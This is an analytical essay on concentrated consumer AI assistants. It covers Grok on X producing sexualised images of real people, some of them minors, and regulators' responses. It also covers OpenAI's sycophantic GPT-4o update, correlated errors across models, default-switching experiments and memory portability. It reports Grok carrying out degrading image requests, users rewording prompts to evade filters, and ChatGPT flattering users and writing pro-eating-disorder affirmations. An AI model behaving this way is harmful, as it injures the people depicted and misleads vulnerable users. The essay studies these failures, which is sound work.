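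Most of the victims were probably not famous, since only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed a recognisable public figure. In several cases, a teenager posted a photo of herself and asked Grok for something innocent, such as a picture of her as a ballerina. Men then replied with sexual or degrading requests about the same photo, and Grok carried them out. The images in the sample came from requests by 8,500 different users.

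Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Fortune (2026) that users had turned photos from her X profile into explicit images, some of which made her look like a minor. She said that after she complained publicly, X removed her paid verified status without notice or a refund. If that is right, she lost a paid service because she complained about harm from an assistant she had not chosen to use.

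### What X changed, and what came before each change

X and xAI first blamed users and the press. On January 3 Musk said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. According to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, journalists who asked about the problem at first received only the reply "legacy media lies".

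X made the first substantial change on the night of January 8, when it began letting only paying subscribers send image requests to Grok's account. By then French authorities had opened an investigation, AI Forensics had published its first count, and the European Commission had ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. Governments in Britain, India and Malaysia were also making inquiries.

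xAI's argument for the paywall was that it could hold paying users to account. That is reasonable as far as it goes, because a payment card is easier to trace than an anonymous account. But the restriction had gaps. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images. Grok's website remained open too, and Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* found that it required no login or proof of age. AI Forensics objected that X was now charging for the capability instead of removing it.

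On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. According to DW, X also blocked users from generating such images with Grok on the platform in countries where they are illegal. In the days before, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. California's attorney general began an investigation on the day of the announcement.

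Apple was also applying pressure privately. In a letter to US senators that became public in April, Apple said it had found both X and the separate Grok app in breach of its App Store rules in January. It had demanded a plan for moderating content, rejected xAI's first fix and threatened to remove Grok. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes Apple as saying that X had substantially resolved its violations but the Grok app had not. Apple approved a later version of the app.

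MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) calls Apple the instigator of the changes. That probably gives Apple too much credit, since several governments were acting in the same two weeks and any of them could have influenced X. But Apple's threat was unusually strong because X, which can survive an angry user, would struggle to attract new users if they couldn't download it on an iPhone. Apple had also been gentler with X than with smaller companies. Daring Fireball's *Why Are Grok and X Still Available in App Stores?* (2026) points out that Apple and Google had removed several small "nudify" apps over the previous two years, while X and Grok stayed available.

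There is little sign that users leaving X forced the corrections. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the site had just had the highest engagement in its history. He didn't mention the images, and other news may have drawn people to X that week, but users had clearly not left en masse. AI Forensics' timeline of the episode lists official investigations, published research and government blocks, but no loss of advertisers. The corrections followed legal threats, publicity and pressure from another platform.

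The changes did reduce the problem on X. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to less than 10% on January 13 and 14. Since X made its second announcement only on the 14th, the paywall or unannounced fixes probably caused much of the drop. Conger and colleagues found afterwards that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

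Some existing images stayed up. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on January 15. In April, NBC News found far fewer sexualised deepfakes from Grok on X, although some users had got around the safeguards by rewording their requests. X replied that it strictly prohibits such images and monitors attempts to evade its filters. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that WIRED had found explicit fakes of celebrities among public creations on Grok's own service. xAI removed the ones WIRED had found.

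### Investigations without a verdict

Almost a year later, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission has decided whether X broke the law.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the British case as of October 14. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties to protect people from illegal content and had not yet issued a provisional finding. The investigation had produced one improvement, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom noticed that accounts without age checks could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this at once. If Ofcom rules against X, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from X, or to have X blocked in Britain.

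The European Commission opened its case on January 26. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of Grok, including whether X sent it a risk report before adding the features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That would be very small for an assistant on a large social network, though other xAI employees may have worked on safety too.

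The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches unrelated to Grok, including misleading blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support. The dispute makes any decision on Grok politically harder for the Commission.

Lawmakers have moved faster than the investigators. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the ban also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. This part is the most relevant to a general assistant like Grok. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of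 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced its existing one.

### Would a separate app have done the same harm?

Some of the harm did not depend on X. Apps for undressing people in photos have existed since about 2019. Grok's own app gained a "spicy" mode in August 2025, months before the surge on X, and eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett* reported that it readily made sexual content featuring celebrities. A separate app can also produce images on a large scale. Musk said people had made more than 34 million images with Grok's new image tool within two days of its release, though he didn't say how many were sexual. According to AI Forensics, the material on Grok's separate service was far more explicit than anything Grok's account posted on X.

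People can also make an image elsewhere and upload it to X. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of AI-generated sexual images on the site goes well beyond Grok.

Because Grok was built into X, where the photos were already posted, users didn't have to find and save one. They could make the request in a few words in an app they already had open, and until January 8 it was free. Grok's account then published the result, usually in the thread where the victim had posted the original. With a separate app, users would have had to post the result themselves, and some would have kept it private. Direct publication therefore added humiliation to the loss of privacy and showed other users how easily they could do the same.

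Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest sites for fake sexual videos of real people. The site hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, far fewer than Grok's 1.8 million images in nine days. The comparison exaggerates the effect of integration because videos took more work to make than Grok images, but integration also changes how much work a tool requires.

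NBC found far fewer of Grok's deepfakes on X after January, even though Grok's website could still make sexual images and users could have copied them to X. This further suggests that many people wouldn't take the extra steps. Some may have carried on in private, where researchers can't count the images, so the total could have fallen by less than the number on X.

Integration can't explain the whole surge, because Grok was already part of X in the nine days before December 31, when its account posted about a fourteenth as many images. Musk's post and the trend that followed caused the increase, although both spread through X. The images also existed only because Grok generated them on request. An assistant that refused such requests could be available in every thread on X without causing this kind of harm.

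Integration also helped people discover and stop the abuse. Because Grok's replies were public, AI Forensics could publish figures within days of the surge, which would have been much harder with private chats. Regulators could also act against X more easily. AI Forensics notes that the EU's Digital Services Act covers Grok on X but not Grok's website and mobile apps, and MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* reports that Ofcom's investigation cannot include xAI. X's own restrictions in January likewise applied only to Grok on X, while Grok's app and website went on making sexual images in private.

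## How far one fault spreads when everyone has the same assistant

Grok's images reached bystanders because its account published them. An assistant that talks to each person privately can also do widespread harm if one change alters what it tells everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the assistant began to flatter its users.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

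### How the update passed OpenAI's tests

During training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to write more answers like those that scored well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

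The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests. Users in a small trial also liked it, since people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before releases, and it released the version because the test and trial results were good. The tests that could stop a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI later called its decision wrong and promised to block future launches over problems of this kind, even when trial results look good.

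The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough complaints and other signs of trouble to act. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, and it finished about 24 hours later, roughly five days after the release began.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update could have reached all of them, though far fewer will have received dangerous advice. These users had chosen ChatGPT and could have switched to another assistant, so the episode is evidence about the effect of a large user base, not about users who can't easily leave. OpenAI's central control over ChatGPT let it spread the fault to all these users in two days and remove it about as fast.

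OpenAI also concluded that a single default personality could not suit so many people, and planned to let users choose among several. This would help those who dislike flattery, but personalities built on one model would probably still share that model's factual mistakes.

### One assistant or four

Farmers who all plant the same variety of wheat can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Researchers have borrowed the farming term "monoculture" to describe many people or institutions depending on the same model and so suffering the same errors. The usual remedy is variety, and a simple calculation shows how much it helps.

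Suppose a billion people use AI assistants, either all sharing one or divided equally among four. Each assistant has a 2% chance every year of developing a fault that harms all its users.

| | One assistant | Four, with independent faults | Four, with correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of people harmed per year | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| Standard deviation | 140 million | 70 million | 117 million |
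| Chance of harm to everyone | 2% | 0.000016% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Chance of harm to anyone | 2% | 7.8% | 2.9% to 4.4% |

The expected number of people harmed is 20 million, or 2% of a billion, whether they all use one assistant or are split among four. Each person's own risk is also 2% in both cases, so someone who cares only about their own safety has no reason to prefer four assistants to one.

The difference is in how the harm is spread over time. With one assistant, a fault harms a billion people once every 50 years on average. With four assistants whose faults are independent, a fault occurs about every 13 years and usually harms 250 million people. All four would fail in the same year about once in six million years.

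The standard deviation measures how far the yearly totals typically lie from their average. Its square, the variance, is

N² × q(1 − q) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

Here N is the number of people, q is each assistant's yearly chance of a fault, k is the number of assistants, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the faults of any two assistants. ρ is 0 if a fault in one makes a fault in the other no more likely, and 1 if they always fail together. With one assistant, the variance is N² × q(1 − q), which gives a standard deviation of 140 million. With four independent assistants, the variance is a quarter as large and the standard deviation is half as large.

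Correlated failures undo much of this improvement. If ρ is 0.6, the standard deviation with four assistants is 117 million. When one assistant fails, each of the others has a 61% chance of failing in the same year, compared with 2% if failures were independent. Four assistants then spread the risk only as well as 1.4 independent ones would, and even with a thousand, the standard deviation would stay above 108 million.

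The last column of the table gives ranges because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all four assistants fail at once. With the same 2% risk and the same correlation of 0.6, all four might never fail together, though three sometimes do, or all four might fail together in 1.2% of years. Chen (2026) proves the general point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and also tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. Based on how often pairs of models failed together, all 67 should have failed on about 2.3% of the problems, but all 67 failed on 5.2%. That was only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, estimating the risk of a universal failure by comparing assistants two at a time may give too low a figure.

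The example is simplified in two important ways. First, a fault rarely affects all of an assistant's users, because a model's answers vary from one conversation to the next. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of copies of the same model. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, so their errors were very similar but not identical.

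Second, the example gives every assistant the same 2% risk. If a careful owner of a single shared assistant halved that risk, the expected harm would fall to 10 million people a year. Dividing users among equally risky assistants can't achieve that reduction. But a careless owner could just as easily double the risk, which would raise the expected harm to 40 million people a year.

### How alike different models' mistakes are

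The correlation of 0.6 is invented, and the true figure must depend on the kind of fault. ChatGPT became more flattering because of OpenAI's own choice of training signals, so there was little reason to expect a rival's assistant to do the same that week. For bad updates like this, the correlation between companies may be close to zero. It should be higher for mistakes that models learn from the same web pages, or for models that share an origin, as Siri AI's models do with Gemini.

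Researchers have mostly studied mistakes in answering questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one dataset of exam questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a second dataset, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

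Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As assistants improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between a model from Google and one from a company called Writer. Yet the two gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, so checking one against the other would have revealed almost nothing.

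The 60% can't replace ρ in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Two assistants might share every mistake but make only one a year. To know how many people a shared fault would harm, we would also need to know how often the assistants make mistakes.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured something closer to ρ. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. The models' errors, meaning the gaps between forecast and outcome, had an average correlation of 0.77 across the three pairs. By the formula above, three forecasters this similar are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

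However, Spiro's definition of error raises the correlation. Two models that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each event has the same outcome for both. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were rather than a shared bias, although all three models did overestimate how often the answer would be yes. The models are also old, and Spiro used a single prompt.

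Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. He compared forecasts that users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, made on the same 179 questions before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The later forecasts were closer to the truth, and he found no significant further shift towards the models' answers. The test was too weak to rule out a small effect. Metaculus users are also practised forecasters who were more accurate than any of the models, so they had less reason to defer to an assistant than someone asking the one in WhatsApp about a rash.

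Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how researchers decide that models agree too much. Kim and colleagues had compared the models with random guessing, which doesn't account for models failing the same question because it is hard. Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty and measured agreement beyond what difficulty would explain. On Kim and colleagues' exam questions, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

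However, the only evidence of a question's difficulty was how many models had got it wrong, so a blind spot shared by all the models would make the affected questions look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed independent of one another, and their similarity appeared only when models from other companies were added. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the exam dataset shows a monoculture. In the other dataset, which covered a wider range of models, they did find some monoculture, mostly among models from the same developer.

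Two assistants can both give a user a wrong answer because the question is hard or because their training was similar. The cause makes no difference to the user, and ρ in the formula measures these joint failures either way. The remedy does depend on the cause. Companies could make their assistants less alike by training them differently, but if the questions are just hard, a fifth assistant would probably fail on them too.

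Counting companies is a poor way to judge how varied their models are. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated numerical quantities, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success with a measure of how differently two models write. They tested how well the two models' answers compressed together, since similar texts compress better together. Models that were far apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers. Tieman and Markou also had groups of five models vote on answers. The groups they chose for variety made only about a tenth fewer errors than other groups of similar ability.

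All these experiments put questions directly to models. A consumer assistant also uses web searches, standing instructions and what it remembers about the user. Different memories would make the assistants' errors less alike, but relying on the same web pages could make them more alike. The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that four assistants are as safe as four independent ones, but they don't provide a reliable value of ρ for Siri, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI.

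### Job applicants who met the same vendor again and again

Evidence from real decisions is scarcer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million job applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers, all of which used software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model then recommended them to the employer or didn't. Employers were unlikely to consider applicants further if the model didn't recommend them.

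Pymetrics had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many jobs shared one. Even different models drew on largely the same games, and an applicant's results stayed on file for 330 days. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% got no recommendation, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. So even people who were rejected for every job they applied for would have been recommended for some others.

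For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections in that experiment fitted the pattern expected if each company decided independently. This suggests that the shared vendor caused the excess, but differences between applicants could also explain some of it. The earlier researchers designed their applications to be about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ. A weak applicant will be rejected by employers who have nothing in common, just as unrelated models can all get a hard exam question wrong. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

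The study also concerns game scores, not chatbots. For consumer assistants, it mainly shows that separate products from one supplier can keep failing the same person, even when each has its own model. A user whose accent or writing style confuses the assistant on their phone might have the same trouble with that company's email assistant.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) takes the other side on hiring, arguing that if the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether employers use one algorithm or many. When a shared algorithm ranks someone low, somebody else gets the job. Simulations by Kim and colleagues suggest that applicants who do get hired end up in jobs they like better, because those the algorithm favours can choose among several offers. The paper accepts that one algorithm is far more likely to be biased against a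 particular group than 90 different algorithms are to all share that bias.

This defence doesn't apply to most advice. If an assistant tells a million people the wrong dose of a medicine, nobody else gets a correct dose as a result. The defence fits better when an assistant sends customers to shops. A café that Xiaowei never mentions loses business to one that it does, so total trade may not change, but the same cafés lose every time.

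### Where ChatGPT and Claude differ

Recommendations are also where assistants seem to differ most. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) at a company called Unusual put 215 shopping and business questions to OpenAI and Anthropic models of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. They wanted to find out whether brands need a separate marketing plan for each assistant.

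The two companies' models agreed on only about 35% of the brands that either recommended in answer to a question. Some of the disagreement was chance, since even the same model changes its list when asked again. But two lists from one model overlapped by 50% to 61%, so changing companies reduced the overlap further. One reason may be that the Anthropic models more often named brands that hadn't come up in their web searches, which suggests that they were relying on what they had learned in training.

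The models were more alike in what they left out. When neither company's models recommended a brand, the reason was the same 95% of the time, usually that the brand hadn't turned up. But most of the missing brands were obscure, and Jack and colleagues calculate that chance alone would have produced 93% agreement. In the few cases where the brand had turned up for at least one company's models, the reasons matched only 15% of the time.

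A shopper who asks two assistants will therefore see more options than one who relies on the assistant in their phone. The study can't show which list is better, because these questions have no single right answer. The shopper also can't conclude from a difference between the lists that either assistant was favouring a sponsor, since honest assistants disagree this much.

### When concentration matters most

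If total harm is proportional to the number of people affected, the expected harm is the same whether everyone uses one assistant or users are split among four. For example, when a wrong timetable makes a thousand people miss a train, the total harm is a thousand times what it would be if one person missed it. Concentration matters more when harm grows faster than the number of people affected.

Suppose an assistant wrongly tells people that their bank is about to fail. If a hundred customers withdraw their savings, the bank pays them and carries on. If a million do so on the same morning, the bank may really fail, and customers who never asked the assistant also lose out. As a rough model, suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of people harmed, so twice as many victims means four times the damage. In the example with a billion users, four independent assistants would then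 cause about 27% of the expected damage that one would, or 71% if their faults had a correlation of 0.6.

Some dangers, however, grow with the number of assistants. A criminal who wants help with a fraud can try each assistant in turn and needs only one that fails to refuse. In the example, the chance that at least one of four independent assistants has a fault is 7.8%, compared with 2% for a single assistant. For this kind of misuse, one carefully guarded assistant could be safer than several.

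Concentration also makes it harder to notice faults that show up only when people compare one assistant with another. ChatGPT's flattery was easier to spot because it appeared suddenly, and users could compare it with the previous week's version. They can't do that with a fault that has been there since launch. If an assistant has always understated the risks of a medicine, its answers look normal to anyone who has never used another assistant.

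Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain how much a second opinion can reveal about an assistant's errors. Suppose one assistant accepts 10% of false claims and a better one accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5% of false claims, so a user who compares them will see them disagree on 90% of the better assistant's errors. If the weaker assistant shares all of the better one's errors, the comparison reveals none of them, and the agreement may make the user more confident.

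They then tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family, so an inaccurate rival is not much use as a check, however different it is.

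One journalist or researcher can make the comparison for everyone. If they find that an assistant gives dangerous advice and its rivals don't, the owner can correct it for all its users. An accurate rival can therefore be valuable even if hardly anyone uses it. If 99% of the billion people used one assistant and 1% used an independent one, the standard deviation would fall only from 140 million to 139 million, but journalists and researchers could compare the two.

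## Can users refuse or replace a bundled assistant?

When journalists find that an assistant gives dangerous advice, its owner may correct it. If the owner doesn't, users have to protect themselves by turning it off, switching to a rival assistant or leaving the platform. How hard each option is depends on the platform.

| Platform | Switching the assistant off | Using a rival's assistant | Leaving the platform |
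|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat | Impossible in June 2026, though users can now switch off its memory | Some phones' own assistants can send messages and start calls | Contacts have to move too, and users have to replace payments and mini programs |
| WhatsApp | Impossible, but users can block it in individual chats | Competition authorities have acted to allow it in the EU and Brazil | Contacts have to move too |
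| iPhone | Possible | Possible, but with less access than Siri AI | Requires a new phone |
| Android | Possible, though Gemini remains in Google's other apps | Possible, but without many of Gemini's abilities | Requires a new phone |
| Windows | Possible, but Office programs have separate switches | Possible, with similar access to the PC | Requires a new operating system or computer |

WeChat and WhatsApp give users the least freedom. They are also the platforms where people depend most on each other's choices.

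Users who can refuse or replace a bundled assistant may still not do so. Most people who could change a default never do, and what would help them depends on why they keep it.

### Why people keep a default

Some people never think about the setting. Some would like to change it but put it off. Some wrongly believe the alternatives are worse, often because they have never tried them. Others have compared the products and prefer the default.

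The usual remedy is a choice screen, which makes people pick a product from a list, for example when they first set up a phone. It gets the attention of people who had never considered the question and saves everyone the trouble of finding the setting. But someone who wrongly believes that every other assistant is worse than Gemini will still choose Gemini, as will someone who has good reason to prefer it and didn't need help.

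Ignorance also seems to stop people from protecting their privacy. In Zou's survey, knowing whether an assistant's maker trains its models on conversations predicted who took protective steps, while concern about privacy, which nearly everyone had, did not. The survey can't show whether the knowledge or the steps came first, since people who look for the setting also learn about the policy.

### Paying people to try Bing

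In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) separated these reasons in a field experiment. Google is the default search engine in its own browser, Chrome, and Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge. In spring 2024 the researchers recruited American computer users from an online survey panel. Participants installed a browser extension that tracked their search engine use until two months after the first survey. The final analysis covers 1,461 people, 96% of whom mostly used Google at the start.

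The researchers asked one randomly chosen group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. This addressed both inattention and the effort of switching, yet only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing. Of the few people who had started with Bing, 14% switched to Google.

The researchers offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks, then had them choose a search engine again without payment. When offered $10, 58% of Google users switched, and a third of those stayed with Bing after the two weeks. They faced the same choice as the first group, but had now used Bing. When the researchers later asked those who stayed why they had done so, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

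The researchers offered a third group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and four in five accepted. The researchers then left them alone, and two months later they still made 46% of their searches on Bing. When asked why, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results. In slightly simplified form, the share of people who use the alternative to their default is

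(1 − φ) × S(Δ − c)

Here φ (phi) is the proportion of people who never pay attention to the choice. Δ (delta) is how much better people think the alternative is, negative if they think it is worse. c is the cost of switching, spread over the time they will use the new product. S is the proportion of attentive people who will choose the alternative, and because tastes differ, some will do so even if most think it is worse. A choice screen removes φ and c but does not change Δ.

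The researchers estimated that φ, the share of users who never pay attention, was 34% and that c was close to zero. If 3% of attentive users would choose a rival, then about 2% of all users would use it, and a choice screen would raise this to 3%. If a trial convinced many people that the rival was better than they had thought, its share could rise much further.

In the researchers' full model, a choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's share of American desktop searches by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 each a year, because many would stay with a search engine they liked less. As a compromise, every browser could start with Bing and ask people to choose some time later. Google's share would then fall by 15 points, and users would be about as well off as before.

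Evidence from the EU fits the prediction for choice screens. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Decarolis, Li and Paternollo found that the choice screen Google introduced on Android phones there had only a small effect on which search engine people used.

The experiment also tested how people react to a worse product. The team secretly reversed the order of results on each page for some of the people it was paying to use Bing, so that the most relevant links came last. These people rated Bing lower than others did, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points. That fall was not statistically significant, although the true fall could have been as large as 9 points. People may therefore notice poor quality and still not leave. The evidence is indirect because these participants were new to Bing, whereas most users of a bundled assistant will have had it for some time.

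The experiment covered only desktop computers, and the researchers suspect that switching is harder on phones. Participants were also younger and better educated than the average American adult, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch for $10. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

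### How assistants differ from search engines

Nearly everyone in the experiment used Google in Chrome, so most had a default they liked. Copilot and Meta AI are more like Bing in Edge, because they come with popular products but few people make them their main assistant. A choice screen might therefore draw more users away from them than it drew from Google. Many of those users would probably pick ChatGPT, the name they know best, so the screen could help the largest assistant company more than small ones. Similarly, Allcott and colleagues expect that choice screens on every device might increase Google's share of search.

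People can also use more than one assistant. Someone with Meta AI in WhatsApp can ignore it and ask ChatGPT. The Google users in the experiment, by contrast, had made about 98% of their searches on Google, so their default determined which search engine they used almost every time.

A two-week trial teaches people less about an assistant than about a search engine. Bing's new users could see whether its links were useful, but when Salvi and colleagues' chatbot steered readers towards sponsored books, most of them did not notice. A trial would not have warned them. Zou found that 76% of people who used Claude ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who knew of it but didn't use it. This gap resembles the improvement in Bing's ratings. But Zou did not randomly assign people to use Claude, so its users may have trusted it from the start. They may also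 be wrong to trust it.

The trial would also be riskier with an unfamiliar agent than with an unfamiliar search engine. The search engine may waste some of the user's time, but a careless agent that could read and send email from the user's phone could do lasting damage before the choice screen appeared.

Two experiments on assistants have asked people about hypothetical products. Zou had participants choose between subscription plans and estimated that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. A survey experiment registered in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry asks Americans to choose among assistants and offers some of them a public-sector option. Such experiments can show what people want when offered a choice, but not how many would replace the assistant already on their phone.

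### Taking an assistant's memory along

Switching search engines is easy partly because a new one doesn't need information about the user, whereas an assistant works better with it. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several AI models, stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it already had the information that he was "crazy about birds". He thought teaching another assistant would take too much effort.

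In June 2026 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT a memory that updates itself as time passes (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). For example, it could stop treating last month's holiday as a future trip. This makes ChatGPT more useful and gives users more to lose by leaving.

Users who switch assistants can now take some of their data with them. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) distinguishes between a user's past conversations and the memory, the profile an assistant has built of them. Most major chatbots let people download their conversations, and Google and Meta let them import such files from other services. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says this can take up to a day. Gemini also accepts a summary written by another assistant, according to Google's *ICYMI* (2026). Claude can import and export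 memory, and Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* says free accounts can import it.

Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* explains the procedure for moving a memory:

1. The user copies a ready-made request from Claude's import page.
2. They paste it into ChatGPT, which writes a summary of what it remembers about them.
3. They paste the summary into Claude and add it to Claude's memory.

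The title is overstated. ChatGPT selects what goes into the summary and may leave out something important, such as a child's allergy. Users can at least read and correct the summary before passing it on.

There is some evidence that one model can take over from another. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested how well models continued conversations that other models had begun. On questions about a text, the largest loss was about four percentage points, when a DeepSeek model took over from a small version of GPT-5. The same small model did about four points better after taking over from Gemini 3. But the second model had access to the whole conversation. A one-page summary of two years of conversations is much harder to work from, and these results don't show how much such a summary preserves.

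Moving everything also has disadvantages, because the new company receives whatever the old one held and handles it under its own rules on training and privacy. Someone might want to bring their job search but leave out a health scare, and the companies' tools don't make that easy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, has built a free program called Selective Memory that searches an exported ChatGPT or Claude file for sensitive conversations and lets the user remove them. It runs entirely on the user's device. But people have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time, so few ordinary users are likely to try it.

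A common format would make transfers more reliable. The Data Transfer Initiative, which works to make personal data easier to move between services, has published one for conversation histories, described in its *AI & Data Portability*. In a joint statement on the website Interoperable Context, last updated on December 7, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion promised to help customers move instructions, documents and "skills" between agents. The promise leaves out conversation histories and memories, which a person would find hardest to rebuild. The companies said that users and platforms may reasonably expect these to stay private within one product. Privacy is a good reason to protect memories from other companies, but a weak reason to refuse to hand them over when their owner asks.

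Even after transferring an assistant's memory, someone who changes agents has to reconnect their email, calendar and shopping accounts, and some services may refuse the new agent. People could also stay with an assistant because their friends use it. If people's assistants start arranging dinners with each other, as in WeChat's test of Xiaowei, someone with a different assistant may have to arrange theirs by hand. The assistant would then have a network effect of its own, which neither a choice screen nor a memory transfer could remove.

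So far, memory may not be why most people stay with an assistant. When Zou asked users why they had chosen their main assistant, Gemini's users gave switching costs a lower score than users of other assistants did. Yet only 38% of them used different assistants for different tasks, the lowest share for any main assistant, compared with 51% of Claude's users. They seem to have settled on Gemini without feeling trapped, much like people who keep searching with Google. This could change as assistants remember more about their users. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* predicts that memory will favour the leading companies unless people can take their history with them.

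### How many people use several assistants

Many people already use an assistant that didn't come with their phone or messaging app, which is the strongest evidence that users are not captive. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* found in a February 2026 survey that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot and 14% for Meta AI. Unlike Microsoft and Meta, OpenAI had no messaging app or operating system of its own to reach users through. Tencent had that advantage too, and its separate Yuanbao app also disappointed the company.

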